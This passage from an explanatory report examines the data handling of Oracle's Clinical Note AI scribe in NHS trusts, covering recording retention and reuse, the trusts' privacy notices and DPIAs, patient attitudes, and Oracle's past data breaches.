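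In its security programme for the health systems it hosts, Oracle commits to storing customers' data in their own country unless both sides agree otherwise. In Britain it keeps its own equipment in data centres run by other companies. It may also give staff temporary access from abroad, so people outside the UK may be able to see data hosted there. The programme covers Millennium and other hosted systems but doesn't name Clinical Note, the AI note-taker. It probably covers Clinical Note too, because Oracle refers readers to the programme in its documentation for the American chart review function.

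Customers may be able to keep recordings after clinicians can no longer play them back. Oracle's *ACR*, an accessibility report on the tool's administrative console, mentions a "Recordings" page with tabs for creating and viewing archives. The report doesn't explain what an archive contains, and a British trust may have different settings.

Deleting recordings early protects privacy but destroys evidence that a trust might need for an audit or a negligence claim. One compromise would be to delete most recordings promptly, keep a small random sample for audit, and change the script so that patients know theirs might be kept.

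A patient can ask for a copy of the recording or transcript while the trust still has it. The trust must then pause any deletion, and has a month to respond. But many patients will spot a mistake only when they read the letter, and by then the trust may have deleted the recording.

### Whether Oracle can use recordings to improve the product

NHS England tells trusts to make sure suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. Its guidance doesn't cover training new AI products, which is subject to different requirements. A patient's implied consent to an AI-written note therefore doesn't extend to training Oracle's next model.

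Oracle hasn't said publicly whether it uses British patients' recordings, transcripts, drafts or signed notes in this way. In a summary of how it develops AI, Oracle (2024) writes that it has standards for acquiring, managing and using data, but doesn't describe them. By contrast, Great Ormond Street tells families that TORTUS doesn't hold patient data or train its AI on it.

The contracts may well forbid Oracle from training models on patients' recordings, but a trust should still check what happens when a clinician reports a bad note. An Oracle engineer might need to hear the recording to find the fault, and a company could describe either listening to the recording or training a model on it as "improving the service".

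Other rules apply once a note is in the patient's record. Barts Health NHS Trust says in its *Privacy* notice that it may share anonymous data with outside organisations if its Data Access Committee agrees that this is in the public interest. If the data has commercial value, Barts arranges for some of the revenue to return to the NHS. These rules cover hospital data in general, and Barts doesn't mention scribe recordings.

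### What three of the pilot trusts tell patients

NHS England's script sends patients to the privacy notice for details. Barts, Imperial and Milton Keynes, three of the four pilot trusts, left those details out of these copies of their notices:

- Barts Health NHS Trust, in a copy from March 2026, writes that it uses AI, assesses any new AI software and always includes a human decision. It doesn't mention an AI scribe. It does cover patients who want to record their own consultations, and asks them to speak to the clinician first "so they can provide consent".
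- Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Patient privacy notice*, in a copy from August 2025, doesn't mention AI scribes or recordings. It links to a fuller notice.
- MKUH's *Privacy Notice* (2024), which Milton Keynes last changed in March 2025, names two uses of AI: an automated voice system that carries out follow-up assessments, and a platform for medical imaging. Neither is Clinical Note.

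The copies of the Imperial and Milton Keynes notices predate the British launch and NHS England's guidance, and either trust may have updated its notice since. Barts has less excuse, because by March it had finished its pilot and announced a wider rollout, though its clinicians may have told every patient in person.

None of the three appears to have published a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the tool. A DPIA is a written assessment of a project's risks to people's data, and NHS England considers one "highly likely to be a legal requirement" for an AI scribe. Barts lists 16 projects for which it completed DPIAs in 2024/25, and Clinical Note isn't among them. The pilot may have started after that year ended, so its absence from the list isn't evidence that Barts skipped the assessment. The trust invites questions about its DPIAs, so patients could ask about this one.

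### What patients think

Neither Oracle nor the pilot trusts have published how many patients refuse Clinical Note, or a survey of patients' views on the storage of their recordings. Deirdre Lyons's patients at Imperial liked the eye contact, and patients in the London study of TORTUS were very satisfied with or without the scribe. But patients can enjoy an appointment in which the doctor looks at them and still dislike having a software company handle the recording.

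A patient's answer could depend on what he knows about the data, which makes a count of refusals alone hard to interpret. No NHS study with published numbers appears to have measured whether patients become less comfortable once somebody explains who handles the recording and for how long. Barts could test this cheaply by giving some clinics, chosen at random, NHS England's script and giving others a longer one that names Oracle, the storage period and any reuse, then comparing the refusals. If many more patients refused after the longer script, some of those who accepted the shorter one had probably agreed only because they knew less.

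### Oracle's security record

Criminals have stolen health data from older Cerner servers and have used Oracle's business software to steal invoices from Barts. Neither theft involved Clinical Note, but both are relevant to how far a trust should rely on Oracle to protect recordings.

The first breach affected American hospitals. AdventHealth, one of the hospital groups, says in its statement *Oracle Health Data Incident* that an intruder got into older Cerner systems as early as 22 January 2025 and took data. Oracle told the group in March. Reuters reporter Singh writes in *FBI investigating cyberattack at Oracle, Bloomberg News reports* that Oracle told customers the data had not yet moved to its cloud storage.

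The stolen data included diagnoses, medicines, test results and social security numbers, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner* (2026). In August 2025, filings with American states accounted for only about 14,500 people. By October 2026, the reported total was nearly 20 million (Kovacs, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*, 2026; Landi, *Oracle Health data breach in 2025 compromised data of 20M people*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that figure from the Texas attorney general, and Oracle hasn't published its own total. All the hospitals that The HIPAA Journal lists as affected are American.

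The delay should worry a British trust more than the age of the servers, because a hospital can't warn patients until it knows who was affected. Two of the hospital organisations received the list of affected patients only in November 2025, ten months after the intruder got in. AdventHealth describes Oracle as a supplier that some of its sites had "previously used". A trust buying Clinical Note should therefore ask what happens to its recordings and transcripts when the contract ends, as well as after each appointment.

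The second theft was from Barts itself. Barts Health NHS Trust's *Cl0p cyberattack update* explains that a criminal group called Cl0p stole files in August 2025 through a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, which the trust used for invoices and other business tasks. The files included the names and addresses of people who owed money for treatment. Barts had no sign that its data was at risk until November, when the files appeared on the dark web. The trust obtained a High Court order against anyone publishing or using them. Oracle has fixed the flaw, which affected many organisations, and Barts states that its patient record and clinical systems were unaffected.

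Hosting Clinical Note's data in the UK helps mainly by keeping it under British law and making it easier for a trust to know where it is, but wouldn't by itself prevent either kind of theft. Deleting recordings quickly gives more direct protection, because deleted recordings can't be stolen. A stolen recording could also be worse than a stolen note, since it contains the patient's voice and all the private conversation that the software left out of the note.

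### Local controls and unapproved apps

In response to concerns about patient data, the government says each trust has its own safeguards. Asked in the House of Lords about AI note-taking, health minister Merron pointed to data protection law and to Caldicott Guardians, who advise each health organisation on protecting and using patient data properly (Merron, 2026, *Hospitals*). Oracle encrypts data that crosses public networks and pays an outside company to try to break into its health systems once a year. These controls are useful, but patients can't judge how well a trust has applied them to Clinical Note without seeing the trust's DPIA or the relevant contract terms.

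A stronger argument for Clinical Note is that clinicians may otherwise use something worse. Spencer West's *The NHS and AI Scribes* (2025), a law firm's article, reports that many clinicians had begun trying scribes before formal NHS guidance existed, and Lyons described the same thing at Imperial. When a consultant uses an app she chose herself, the trust probably has no contract with the company that makes it and can't order that company to delete anything. If the patient asks for a copy of his recording, the trust may not know it exists. Barts, by contrast, can demand answers from Oracle about where it stores recordings, when it deletes them and whether it reuses them, and can put the answers in its privacy notice.
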